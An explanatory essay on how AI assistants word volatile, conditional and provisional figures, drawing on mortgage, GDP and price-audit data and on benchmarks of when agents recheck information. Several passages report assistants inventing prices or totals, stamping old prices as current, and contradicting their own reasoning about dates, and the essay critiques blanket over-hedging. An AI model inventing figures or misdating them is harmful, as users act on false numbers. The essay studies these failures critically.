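# How AI assistants should present figures that are volatile, conditional or provisional

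## Three kinds of figure that can change before a user acts

Many questions that users ask AI assistants call for a number, such as the price of a flight, the interest rate on a loan or the growth of the economy last quarter. Often that number will have changed by the time the user books, borrows or decides, so the assistant has to give the figure and also make clear that it may change. It can fail by scaring the user away from a usable number, or by putting the warning where nobody reads it. Lenders, currency dealers and government statisticians faced the same problem long before chatbots did, and the way they word their figures is a good place to start.

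Figures change for different reasons, and what the user needs to be told depends on the reason. A volatile figure is correct when the user reads it but keeps changing. For example, any new trade can change a share price while the exchange is open, so the price is of little use without an as-of time, which is when somebody last checked the figure against its source. Financial reporters routinely include one. *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (The Vindicator, 2026) gives the yield on ten-year US government bonds as 5.10% "at midday" on Thursday 3 December.

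A conditional figure, such as a mortgage rate quoted before a credit check, holds only if stated conditions are met. The American 30-year fixed mortgage rate averaged 7.21% that Thursday, according to Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders and publishes a weekly average. The Vindicator notes that a particular borrower may qualify for a higher or lower rate, depending on income, credit and other factors. An as-of time doesn't account for this difference because the lender has not yet assessed the applicant, so the statement has to name the condition.

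A provisional figure is a first estimate of something that has already happened, and its publisher expects to revise it as more data arrive. Early estimates of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, are provisional. On 29 October 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimated in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that GDP had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the quarter that ended on 30 September. Four weeks later, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because BEA now had higher numbers for investment and consumer spending.

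A figure like that is more useful with an expected size of revision, which can be estimated from past revisions. According to BEA (2023), growth estimates move by half a percentage point on average, up or down, between the first estimate and the second. Because an average doesn't show how large the bigger revisions can be, BEA (2021) suggests building a range from the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the revisions scatter, which it puts at 0.63 points. If revisions follow a bell curve, about nine in ten fall within 1.645 standard deviations of their average, or roughly one point either way. "3.4%, give or take a point" would have included the 4.3% that followed.

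The kinds overlap. A mortgage quote is conditional on the borrower and also volatile, because market rates change. The kind depends more on the sentence than on the number. "The average was 7.21% on 3 December" is a fixed historical figure, "the mortgage rate is 7.21%" is volatile, and "you would pay 7.21%" is conditional, because nobody can confirm it until a lender has seen the application.

### Is it right now, and will it still hold?

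People who hedge a figure often don't distinguish between doubt about whether it is correct when they give it and doubt about whether it will still be correct when the user acts.

Mortgage rates are an example of a volatile figure. An old copy of Freddie Mac's *Mortgage Rates* page gives the average as 6.66% "this week" without dating the week. An assistant that found this copy in December 2026 and repeated the sentence would be wrong. The monthly payment on a 30-year, $400,000 loan is about $147 higher at 7.21% than at 6.66%. The assistant should check a newer version of the page before giving the rate.

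A figure can be correct when an assistant gives it and change the next day. Mortgage News Daily, a trade publication, keeps a daily index of the rates that lenders offer to borrowers with the best credit. Its *Mortgage Rates Mostly Hold Steady* (2026) put the index at 7.44% on Thursday 3 December. On Friday a jobs report showed that the US had lost 6,000 jobs in November, where forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the index fell to 7.37% (Mortgage News Daily, *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data*). An assistant that gave 7.44% on Thursday evening gave the correct figure, and rechecking that evening would not have turned up Friday's.

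How much this matters depends on how long after the assistant's answer the user acts. The faster a figure moves, the less time the user can rely on it after its as-of time. The index moved by 0.07 points overnight, which the publication called larger than average. Freddie Mac's weekly average moved by 0.19 points between 15 October and 3 December, and by more than 1.2 points between its low of 5.98%, shortly before late February, and December. A user who plans to settle terms with a lender this afternoon can nearly ignore such movement, but one who is still looking at houses can't.

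Assistants should keep these two doubts separate because they call for different responses from the user. A user who is told that a figure may be inaccurate has reason to find a second source, while one who is told that it may change by Monday has reason to hurry or to ask the lender for a commitment. If the assistant doesn't make clear which doubt it means, the user can't tell which to do.

A provisional figure can be reported correctly and still be revised later. An assistant that gave third-quarter growth as 3.4% on 10 November would have reported the published estimate correctly, but the next estimate was 4.3%, 0.9 points higher. For figures like this, the name of the version ("advance estimate") is more useful than a date alone. The 4.3% may also be revised, since a third estimate is due on 23 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised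 to 4.3%* (2026).

A simpler source of confusion is that different measurements can each pass for "the mortgage rate". On the Thursday when the daily index stood at 7.44%, Freddie Mac's average was 7.21%. Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Applications Retreat as Refinancing Slows* (2026) reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' group, had an average of 7.28% for the week ending 27 November. On a $400,000 loan, the gap between the highest and lowest of these rates is about $63 a month, compared with about $19 for Friday's fall. That week, an assistant that said whose average it was quoting would have told the user more than one that gave only the hour.

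### Firm and indicative quotes

Traders call a quote firm if it binds the party that gives it, usually until a stated time, and indicative if it doesn't. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee, which maintains a code of conduct for currency markets, asks dealers to make clear whether their prices are "firm or merely indicative".

A customer who asks for a firm quote can still decline it. If the customer accepts, the quote becomes a confirmed transaction and the risk that the market moves passes to the dealer, as the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Commentary on Principle 11* explains. Accepting an indicative quote only starts a new request. Sample broker's terms collected by Law Insider, a library of contract clauses, treat such an order as placed at whatever rate the broker offers at that moment, and warn that this rate may differ from the quote. An assistant that passes on a rate from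 a web page is giving an indicative quote, even if its wording sounds definite.

A mortgage rate becomes firm with a rate lock, a lender's promise to hold the rate until the loan closes. Rates can change daily and sometimes hourly, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *What's a lock-in or a rate lock on a mortgage?* Locks typically run for 30, 45 or 60 days. Extending one may be expensive, and a borrower with a lock may miss out if rates fall later.

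A lock takes away the market's movement but leaves the conditions in place. The rate can still change if the borrower's credit score changes, if the lender cannot document a bonus or overtime pay, if the borrower alters the down payment, or if the appraiser values the house higher or lower than expected. So "firm" does not mean "unconditional", and an assistant that tells a user the rate is now safe has left something out. (Other figures sit between firm and indicative. US rules, for instance, limit how far some closing costs may rise above a lender's written estimate.)

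GDP has no such step, and the bureau keeps updating its estimates after the third one, every autumn and more thoroughly about every five years (BEA, 2026). Revisions also grow with time. According to BEA, the first estimate differs from the latest available one by an average of 1.2 points, more than twice its average difference from the second. A user who wants the figure for a talk next week therefore needs a different range from one building a ten-year comparison.

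### What a full statement can contain

A general disclaimer is a fixed warning attached to every answer, such as "this may be inaccurate". A specific caveat is a statement about one figure: when it was checked, what could change it, or by how much. A full statement can have five parts, shown below for the three everyday examples.

| Part | Share price | Mortgage rate before the credit check | First GDP estimate |
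|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Price of the last trade | 7.21%, Freddie Mac's 30-year average | 3.4% annual rate |
| As-of time | Minute of that trade | 3 December 2026 | 29 October 2026, advance estimate |
| What it depends on | Orders to buy and sell | Credit, income, loan amount, appraisal | Data still to arrive |
| Likely size and direction of change | The share's usual move over the user's delay | A 0.07-point move in a day is larger than average; direction unknown | About 0.5 points by the second estimate, up or down |
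| Step that makes it firm | A completed trade | A rate lock | None |

Few answers need all five parts. Direction is the one most often left out for good reason, because if anyone could reliably predict which way a share price would move, traders would already have moved it. In early December, The Vindicator reported that inflation data had raised the odds that the Federal Reserve would increase its key interest rate the following week. But bond investors had the same news, and lenders price mortgages off the bond market, so mortgage rates may already have reflected it. An assistant that used this news to tell a user "rates are about to rise" would be making its own forecast.

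### Missing and needless caveats

An assistant can err by presenting a changeable figure as settled (a missing caveat) or by hedging a settled figure (a needless caveat).

A missing caveat can harm the person who acts on the figure. A house-hunter who saw an average mortgage rate of just under 6% early in 2026, assumed it was fixed and borrowed $400,000 in December would owe roughly $325 a month more than planned, by The Vindicator's calculation. A missing caveat can also harm the source of the figure. Boak (2026) reported in *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake'* that President Trump took the November revision as proof that the figures published before the midterm elections were "FAKE", and demanded an investigation. Such revisions are routine, and BEA schedules them in advance. It had put the word "advance" in the title of the October release and printed the date of the next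 estimate below the figures. Repeating the 3.4% without that label makes it easier to mistake a routine revision for proof of fakery.

Needless caveats also do harm, though it is harder to notice. A user who asks what Freddie Mac's average was on 3 December, and is told that it "may have changed", has to check a number that cannot change. If the same warning appears on settled and unsettled figures, users cannot tell from it which are which. Taken far enough, caution leaves the user with no figure at all. BEA makes this argument about its own work. The most complete data can take years to arrive, but a GDP figure published only every five years would be of little use to anyone who has to make a decision now.

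Any fair count of an assistant's mistakes has to include both missing caveats and needless ones, because an assistant can easily eliminate one kind by committing the other. For example, an assistant that hedges everything never omits a caveat, but it adds needless ones.

### One mortgage question, three answers

Suppose that on Saturday 5 December 2026 a user asks what rate to expect on a 30-year mortgage of $400,000. The assistant could give the bare number:

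> The rate on a 30-year fixed mortgage is 7.21%.

It could hedge heavily:

> Mortgage rates are currently around 7.21%, but they change constantly and can vary widely. This figure may be inaccurate or out of date, and your rate could differ significantly. I am not a financial adviser, so I recommend consulting a qualified professional before making any financial decision.

Or it could attach a specific caveat:

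> The US average for a 30-year fixed mortgage was 7.21% on Thursday 3 December, according to Freddie Mac. Your rate could be higher or lower, depending on factors like your credit and income. Lenders can change their rates daily, though a move of 0.07 points in a day would be larger than usual. If you ask for a lock, a lender can hold a rate for you, typically for 30 to 60 days.

All three versions contain the same number. In the heavily hedged version, nearly everything after the number would apply equally to a car loan quote, and "inaccurate or out of date" doesn't make clear whether the user should look for a better source or act quickly. The version with the specific caveat is about eight times as long as the bare number, which is a real drawback for somebody reading on a phone. To write it, the assistant also has to keep the date and the publisher attached to the 7.21% from the moment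 it fetches the figure.

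## How often chatbots state the current price

Dating a price doesn't help if the price is wrong. In 2026 several companies measured how often chatbots get prices right, mostly by comparing answers about shopping and business software with sellers' published prices. Most of these companies sell something that looks more valuable if chatbots are unreliable, and their methods mostly can't distinguish outdated prices from ones that were never right. Researchers have run a more careful test on financial data.

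### Audits of shopping and software prices

In September, Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, published an audit of the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked each version 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen, repeated every question five times, and collected 8,794 answers. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), 913 answers gave a price that Product.ai could verify, and 85% of those matched the current listed price. When the price was wrong, the median error was $300. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong".

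If that holds generally, vague wording is a poor remedy, because "about $900" allows for an error of $20 but not one of $300. The median doesn't show what caused the errors, though. A $300 error on a laptop could come from an expired discount or from quoting the price of a different model, and only the expired discount would involve a price that had changed. The 913 answers also come from at most 220 questions, so a few difficult products could account for many of the errors.

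The audit figure that made headlines was 86%, the share of questions that produced a repeatable factual conflict. One of two conflicting answers may well be right, so this is not an error rate, although it was presented as one in the headline of Cawley's article. Product.ai also counted "costly errors", which ranged from 14% for paid Perplexity to 56% for free Gemini, with paid ChatGPT at 17%. Only 15% of the checkable prices were wrong overall, so these rates presumably include mistakes about things other than price.

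BeSeenByAI, which sells services that help websites appear in AI answers, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity what brands cost when their websites showed no price anywhere. The test covered 136 such websites, and the chatbots had web search on. About 78.5% of the answers stated a price anyway, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026). The share was 96.7% for a control group of 50 pages that did show a price.

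The 78.5% isn't an error rate either, because a review site may carry a genuine price that the company leaves off its own pages, and about a third of the answers didn't cite the company's own site. The firm's hand check of conflicting answers is more informative. Different assistants gave different numbers for 39.2% of the sites where it could compare answers, and its researchers examined all 38 cases. In 17, the numbers belonged to different plans or billing periods, so both could have been true. Ten involved a wrong number for the right company, and six involved a different business with the same name. Four pairs were effectively identical, and one case was the researchers' own data error. BeSeenByAI ran the test only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary from day to day.

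A third audit is much smaller but easier to check, because it lists every amount. On 1 December, AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) compared 20 ChatGPT answers about business software with copies of the vendors' pricing pages from the same morning. AIBuilder Marketplace, which lists and reviews software, had a usable copy for 17 of the answers. In eight, every amount appeared on the vendor's page. Another eight contained at least one amount that did not, and the remaining answer matched only in another currency. With so few answers, the true share containing an amount not on the vendor's page could plausibly be from 26% to 69%.

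An amount missing from the page isn't necessarily wrong. AIBuilder Marketplace notes that it may come from a page about add-ons, from another region's price list, or from converting an annual price to a monthly one. The count of eight also doesn't reflect how many of an answer's amounts were missing. In the answer about Kinsta, a web host, one of the ten amounts was missing from the page, while in the answer about Proton, which sells encrypted email, all six were.

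Bad sources don't obviously explain these mismatches. A companion study, AIBuilder Marketplace's *Who do AI engines cite for software pricing?* (2026), found that 62 of the 73 citations in the same 20 answers pointed to the vendor's own site. It suggests, but did not test, that a chatbot may pick up the headline price and drop the small print. For example, a page might show $10 a month in large type for customers who pay for a year in advance. An answer that gives only "$10 a month" leaves out that condition.

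### Lookups, calculations and memory

Chatbots do better when the seller publishes the exact number that the user wants. In July 2026, CostBench's *How Accurately Does a Search-Grounded AI Model Quote Software Pricing?* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on 110 products with search turned on. The model's monthly prices matched CostBench's records for 81% of products, but its totals for a team of 25 matched for only 34%. In 24 cases the model invented the total, for instance by making up a per-user discount.

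CostBench runs a price database, so it has an interest in the result, but it also checked its own records. Of the first four suspected mismatches that its staff compared with vendors' pages, three were CostBench's own mistakes. In one case, the database had stored a German company's prices in dollars instead of euros. Any audit that scores answers against a stored price list can count some correct answers as errors in this way.

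When a model can't search, the main question is whether it should give a number at all. Toolradar's *AI Assistants Name the Right SaaS Price Only 20% of the Time* (2026) asked three models to give, from memory, the price of the cheapest paid plan for each of 70 software tools. Toolradar promotes a price feed as the solution to the errors it found.

| Model, without web access | Correct | Wrong | No usable price |
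|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.1% | 35.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.9% | 2.9% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.4% | 5.7% | 92.9% |

GPT-5.5 gave the fewest wrong prices, while Claude Sonnet 5 gave the most right ones. Declining is reasonable for a model that cannot check, but it leaves the user without a price. Models decline far less often when they can search. In a smaller CostBench experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded that it had no current pricing in 24 of 40 answers from memory, but in only one of 40 with search.

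### Financial figures with a fresh answer key

A fixed answer key goes out of date as soon as prices move. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing a short program with each question instead of an answer. One question asks for the closing price of Beijing Automotive, a carmaker listed in Hong Kong, on the latest trading day. Each day a script moves the program's dates forward, runs it against a professional financial data service and saves the result under that day's date. The question's wording never changes, and no person or language model decides the answer. *LiveSearch* scores each response against the saved result for the same date.

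These daily results also show how quickly answers go out of date. Wang and colleagues compared the correct answers to 109 questions, mostly about shares and funds, on 14, 15 and 16 September. The answers to 76 of the questions changed at least once. Someone who repeated the previous day's answers would have got 66 questions wrong on the 15th and 68 on the 16th, even allowing for small numerical differences.

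The researchers gave six models ordinary web search, but not the professional data service. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 76.7%, Claude Opus 5 76.2%, GPT-6 Astra and Step 5 Preview 74.5% each, GLM-5.3 73.3% and Kimi K3 70.9%. Most of the researchers work at StepFun, which makes Step 5 Preview. These scores probably understate how models do on everyday questions, because the researchers had dropped the question types that all five models answered correctly in a preliminary run. The questions used to track changes were all in Chinese, and many concerned obscure securities.

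In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues ran three models on the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September. The correct answer changed between those dates for 56 questions and stayed the same for 29. Over both days, the three models together got 70% right in the changed group and 64% in the unchanged group. If old pages were the main problem, the models should have done worse on the changed group. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap itself means little, but it gives no sign that recent changes caused the models' errors.

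Most of the errors the researchers describe came from using pages that didn't match the question. The models usually searched several times and compared two or three pages. Some then used a share price that a website had adjusted for past dividends and splits by a different method. For a thinly traded share, some reported the latest calendar day, when nobody had traded, instead of the last day with a trade. Others took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a site that collects figures, which gave 1.247% when the official value was 1.2439%.

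An earlier test, FinSearchComp, refreshes only some of its answers. Wang and colleagues describe it as 635 questions that experts wrote in two languages and divided into three tiers. Scripts update the answers in the time-sensitive tier after the market closes, but the most complex tier deliberately asks about the past. The test is therefore less suited to measuring whether a model can answer a complicated question about today's figures.

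### Which errors a date would reveal

Chatbots often state old prices in tests designed to find them. In July 2026, Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* tested 15 assistants on 50 questions in German and English. The correct answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, and about 18% of the assistants' answers to these were outdated or wrong. They made no mistakes on the six facts that had stayed the same. Out of 100 answers each, Claude made no errors, ChatGPT made 8, Gemini 16 and Copilot 52. However, only six of the 44 changed facts were prices or official amounts.

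Two current prices for the same product can also differ. MediaPost reports on a study by the firm Productrise, which entered the same shopping queries in Google's AI Mode and ordinary Google search at the same moment. When a product appeared in both, its prices differed 38.1% of the time, even though their timestamps would have been identical. Productrise attributes this to ranking, since ordinary search favours the lowest price and AI Mode doesn't.

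The table sorts the errors by what an answer would need to include for the user to notice them.

| Error | Example | Would an as-of time reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated page or memory | €49 a month for Germany's Deutschlandticket travel pass, which cost €63 in 2026 (Search Engine World) | Yes, if the date is genuine | A link to the seller's current price |
| Wrong plan or billing period | 17 of BeSeenByAI's 38 disagreements | No | The plan's name and how often the customer pays |
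| Wrong company | 6 of the same 38 | No | The company's full name and website |
| Invented number | 24 of CostBench's 110 team totals | No | The price per user and the sum |
| Another seller or definition | AI Mode and ordinary search (MediaPost) | No | The seller, or the exact measure |

BeSeenByAI's hand check found 33 real disagreements, excluding the identical pairs and the researchers' own error. In 23 of these, the assistants had mixed up plans, billing periods or companies, so a date could have exposed at most the other ten. This probably understates the problem of old prices, because the check misses cases where two assistants repeat the same outdated price. Search Engine World's test tends to overstate it, because its questions were mostly about things that had changed. Neither shows what share of everyday price errors comes from old information.

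When an assistant gives an outdated price, it has to say when somebody last checked that price with the seller. If it takes the price from a two-year-old review, saying that it checked the page today would be true but wouldn't give the user that date. Assistants may often get prices secondhand like this. PPC Land reports that a simulated Claude agent researching 100 business software products ran into access errors in nearly a third of its runs, and that many of those runs took prices and features from third-party blogs instead.

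An old date can mislead too. In mid-September, one LiveSearch program returned a Chinese deposit rate of 1.30% with an observation date of 15 January. This was still the latest value, but giving only the January date would have made it look eight months out of date. An assistant could avoid this by writing "1.30%, last published on 15 January and still the latest figure on 16 September".

These audits don't report how often assistants state an as-of time. A count would also have to check whether the dates are true. Mistral's assistant gave the Deutschlandticket's 2024 price, €49, as the cost "in 2026". Search Engine World found the same problem in an answer from Qwen, which called the iPhone 16 Apple's current model "as of July 2026", about ten months after the iPhone 17 came out. An assistant can avoid this by copying the date from its source and telling the user when the source has none.

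## How long a figure stays good, and when an agent should look again

Users can see from an as-of time how old a figure is, but they also need to know roughly how quickly that kind of figure changes. A bank's deposit rate from three hours ago is probably still right, but a share price that old almost certainly isn't. An assistant working as an agent, looking things up and making bookings over several steps, also needs to know this to decide when to check a figure again.

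### A fare that changes every two days

Some figures stay the same for a while and then jump, as air fares often do. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give a simple formula for how long such a figure lasts. It assumes that changes occur at a constant rate, r, so a fare is just as likely to change in the next minute whether it is an hour old or a week old.

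The formula comes from dividing the waiting time t into n short steps. The fare stays unchanged during each step with probability 1 − rt/n, so it stays unchanged through all of them with probability (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The waiting time starts when somebody last checked the fare, which may be well before the assistant answers. It is therefore the fare's age when the user reads it plus the delay before action:

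> Probability that the figure still holds = exp(−r × (age + delay)) = exp(−r × age) × exp(−r × delay)

A fresh check resets the age to zero, which raises the first factor to 1. It doesn't change the second factor, so the probability can never exceed exp(−r × delay). Merimi and colleagues call this limit the freshness ceiling.

Suppose a fare changes on average every two days, so r is 0.5 per day. The assistant checked it 3 hours ago (0.125 days), and the user will buy the ticket a day from now. The probability that the fare will not have changed between the check and the purchase is exp(−0.5 × 1.125), or 0.57. If the assistant checks again before answering, this rises only to exp(−0.5), or 0.61. For the same fare, the results can be very different if the last check is older or newer, or if the user buys sooner or later.

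| Last check | User buys in an hour | User buys in a day | User buys in three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just now | 98% | 61% | 22% |
| 3 hours ago | 92% | 57% | 21% |
| 2 days ago | 36% | 22% | 8% |

Checking a figure again helps most when it is old and the user is about to act. If the user won't book for three days, replacing a three-hour-old fare with a fresh one makes almost no difference.

The constant rate is a strong assumption, and Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts tend to change in bursts. If the airline instead changed the fare exactly every 48 hours, and the assistant didn't know when the last change was, the probability in the example would be 44% instead of 57%. For official statistics, which change on scheduled dates, the next release date is more useful than a rate. The formula also treats a $2 rise and a $200 rise alike, and counts a fare as changed even if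 it rises and then falls back.

The rate also has to fit the kind of figure. In the LiveSearch test, about 60% of the 109 tracked answers changed on each of two days. If all had changed at the same constant rate, only about 16 would have lasted through both days, but 33 did. Some figures changed daily and others hardly ever, so an average rate for the whole set describes neither group well.

When a total depends on several figures that change independently, it changes at the sum of their rates. If a trip's fare and hotel price each change every two days on average, the total changes once a day on average. Even if the assistant has just checked both prices, the chance that the total still holds tomorrow is only 37%.

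### A share price that never stops moving

The decay formula is little use for a share that trades all day. The price changes so often that it will almost certainly change within an hour, but the difference hardly matters to a user who reads $100.00 and pays $100.12. This user needs a range that shows how far the price is likely to move.

Traders measure such movement by its volatility, the standard deviation of percentage price changes, usually stated per year. If a share's moves in separate periods are independent and equally variable, their variances add up, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. A year has about 252 trading days, so a share with an annual volatility of 30% has a daily volatility of 30% divided by the square root of 252, or about 1.9%. With 6.5 hours of trading a day, dividing again by the square root of 6.5 gives about 0.7% an hour.

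If the moves also follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations. A $100 share would then have a 95% chance of being within about $1.45 of its current price in an hour, and within about $3.70 in a day. Here too, a fresh check makes little difference when the delay is long. Using a price that is 15 minutes old raises the standard deviation for tomorrow only from 1.89% to 1.93%.

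These ranges are least reliable around events such as company results, when volatility jumps and users most need them. Very large moves also happen more often than a bell curve predicts. The hourly figure is probably too high for a quiet hour, because it spreads a full day's movement over the hours of trading even though part of that movement happens overnight. An assistant can still use the calculation to write "this share typically moves by about 2% in a day", which is more informative than "prices may fluctuate".

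### Using news that arrives after the decision

If the delay before action sets a limit, only information that arrives during the delay can help. Merimi and colleagues tested this with fictional decisions about restaurants, train journeys, hikes and purchases, each followed by a stream of invented news. In one example, a user asks at 13:05 for a restaurant to walk to that evening, and the assistant picks Lovage Corner. The restaurant is in Bellhaven, a district that gets its electricity from the Gorran substation. At 18:40, the grid operator announces that it must shut Gorran down for urgent work. The user plans to eat at 20:30 and can still change restaurants until 19:00, but the notice mentions neither Lovage Corner nor Bellhaven.

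The researchers built three sets of decisions. Without later news, the assistant's original choices were right when it was time to act in 45.5% of 110 decisions in the first set, 36% of 75 in the second and 50% of 128 in the third. These results follow from the test's design, although the paper presents them as confirmation of the ceiling. An assistant that receives no news keeps its choice, so its accuracy must equal the share of decisions that later events did not affect. In the third set, the researchers fixed that share at half. The test therefore doesn't show that real facts change at a constant rate.

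The results with later news are more informative. In the second set, a simple keyword search matched each notice to the decisions it might affect, and the models then reconsidered those decisions. Accuracy rose from 36% to 98.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 97.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.3% for Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba.

Keyword search worked less well in the third set, where half of the decisive notices used another name for the district or operator, or mentioned only something upstream, such as the substation. Claude's accuracy there was 78.9%. The researchers then had Claude write down, at the time of each decision, which events would overturn it. Searching with these "watch conditions" as well raised Claude's accuracy to 91.4%, but Qwen3-235B reached only 64.1% and the much smaller Ministral 8B 61.7%.

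Most of the remaining errors were about timing. Given only the notices related to its choice, Claude kept all 64 choices that should have stood, while Qwen3-235B kept 41% of them and Ministral 8B kept 19%. Both Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every choice affected by a disruption that would end before the user arrived. A simple rule that discarded notices about later disruptions raised Qwen3-235B's score from 85.3% to 92.0% in the second set, though with only 75 decisions that gain could be chance.

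Sending more news sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B, another small model, was 71.8% accurate on the first set when it received a selection of similar notices, but 55.5% accurate when it received every notice published while a decision was open, about 116 on average.

These streams contain closures and power cuts rather than prices, and real news is messier. For a fare, the update is usually the new fare itself, so an agent doesn't need to search the news for it. The agent still has to check again before the user pays, and apply any update to the right date.

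### When people would look again

People can sense when a price is worth checking again without calculating how quickly it goes out of date. To test whether models can too, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues built a dataset called TicToc, described in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026). It has 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, more than twice as many of each as in an earlier version of the paper, *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2025). GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-made examples, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones. In each conversation, an assistant looks something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that the assistant could answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again.

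Every conversation has three versions that differ in how long the user waits before asking the last question. The length of these waits depends on how fast the subject changes.

| Scenario | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for a share | About 3 seconds | About 3 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Flight search | About 3 minutes | About 3 hours | About 3 days |
| A bank's advertised interest rate | About 3 minutes | About 3 days | About 3 months |

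At least five people voted on each version, on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). The researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference and dropped the other 2,576. According to a summary of *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) on the website of co-author Zahra Sodagar, voters preferred a direct answer for 1,904 of the remaining versions and a new tool call for 1,112. Voters mostly agreed with each other, but the researchers had also discarded the entire survey of anyone who repeatedly chose to check after a short gap but not after a longer one. The votes also measure what people consider sensible, not whether the figure had changed.

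Because the two groups differ in size, TicToc uses a balanced score:

> Score = ½ × (share of "check again" cases in which the model called the tool + share of "answer" cases in which it did not)

A model that always calls the tool gets a balanced score of 50%, and so does a model that never calls it. The model that never calls it would have scored 63% under plain accuracy. The balanced score prevents a model from doing well by making only one kind of mistake.

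The paper's description of the votes mistakenly assigns mean scores below 0.5 to the group that prefers a tool call, although 0 is a vote for answering directly. If the researchers had also swapped the groups when scoring the models, every score would be inverted, and a model reported at 65% would really be at 35%. This is unlikely, because the appendix on training uses the scale correctly, and a prompt telling models to check again after days but not after minutes raised the scores of the strongest reasoning models. With the groups swapped, following that advice would have lowered their scores.

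None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. This is a poor result, because the test left out the cases that people found difficult. Without timestamps the scores were close to chance, as expected when a model can't tell how much time has passed. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", added between one and four points for a few models and nothing for most.

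Many models called tools more often in both groups when given timestamps. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar gaps. This suggests that the models were partly using the number of messages as a stand-in for time.

A one-line reminder to consider the time elapsed had no effect, and the longer prompt with example rules helped only the strongest reasoning models. Further training did more. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, giving more weight to cases where the voters agreed. They trained on 50 scenarios and tested on 26 others, so a model couldn't just memorise that flight prices need checking. According to the summary, performance improved substantially across the models.

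*TIME* (2026) found that training brought a similar benefit on a different test, which asks models to reason from clues about time. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 37.4 before training and 64.8 after.

### Newer models know the date but don't always use it

The models in TicToc are now old. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer ones on a related problem. In one invented conversation, in Chinese, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, then returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The models can call a clock, but they aren't told that the appointment has passed.

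Four of the five models nearly always called the clock. Even so, of the 92 answers that followed a clock call and that the judges could classify, 42 treated the appointment as upcoming. In many cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed, then told the user to prepare anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 21.

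Putting today's date in the user's message cut the mistakes from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs of answers. Adding a note that the scheduled date had passed cut them from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. Elapsed times helped much less in TicToc, probably because the model still had to judge how long the information would last, which Su and colleagues' note made unnecessary. So if a price quote has expired, the software around the model should state this, instead of supplying two dates and leaving the model to compare them.

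As a side effect of the note, the model used wording associated with a completed appointment in 54% of the answers that followed it, although nobody had told it whether the user went. An assistant could make a similar mistake with a quote by assuming that the user accepted it before it expired.

Even a stated deadline doesn't guarantee that an agent will act in time. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with items such as web links and access tokens, many of which expire after a set time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 77.8% of its attempts. The other 22% weren't all missed deadlines, because some failures came from altering an item. Newer models weren't reliably better. Successive GPT-5 versions scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%.

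### Check again, give the time, or watch

An agent with a three-hour-old fare can check it again, answer with the as-of time, or offer to watch for changes. Checking is usually quick and cheap. *ToolCaching* (2026) puts a typical search at 0.7 to 2 seconds and about $5 per 1,000 calls, or half a cent each. The fare in the earlier example has about a 6% chance of having changed in three hours, so checking costs about 8 cents per change found. For a fee that changes once a year, the same check would cost about $15 per change found, and nearly every user would wait for a check that found no change.

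This favours rechecking each kind of figure on its own schedule. *ChurnBench* (2026) tested such a schedule on stored business data. With a store built 28 days earlier, agents made 4 errors from outdated data in 180 tasks when the system refreshed each kind of record on its own schedule, and 45 when it refreshed nothing. With a one-day-old store, they made 7 errors with or without the refreshes.

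An agent that is about to buy something should check, at the moment of payment, whatever the user's decision depends on. A user who has agreed to pay up to $400 doesn't need to be interrupted because the fare rose from $352 to $355. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied the same issue with agents that change company databases. A safeguard that stopped the agent whenever the record had a new version blocked 80% of actions that were still safe. One that rechecked only the conditions for the action blocked none of them. Neither safeguard allowed an action that violated those conditions, but the second missed all five extra hazards that the conditions didn't cover. An agent that checks only the $400 limit would likewise miss that the fare no longer includes a bag.

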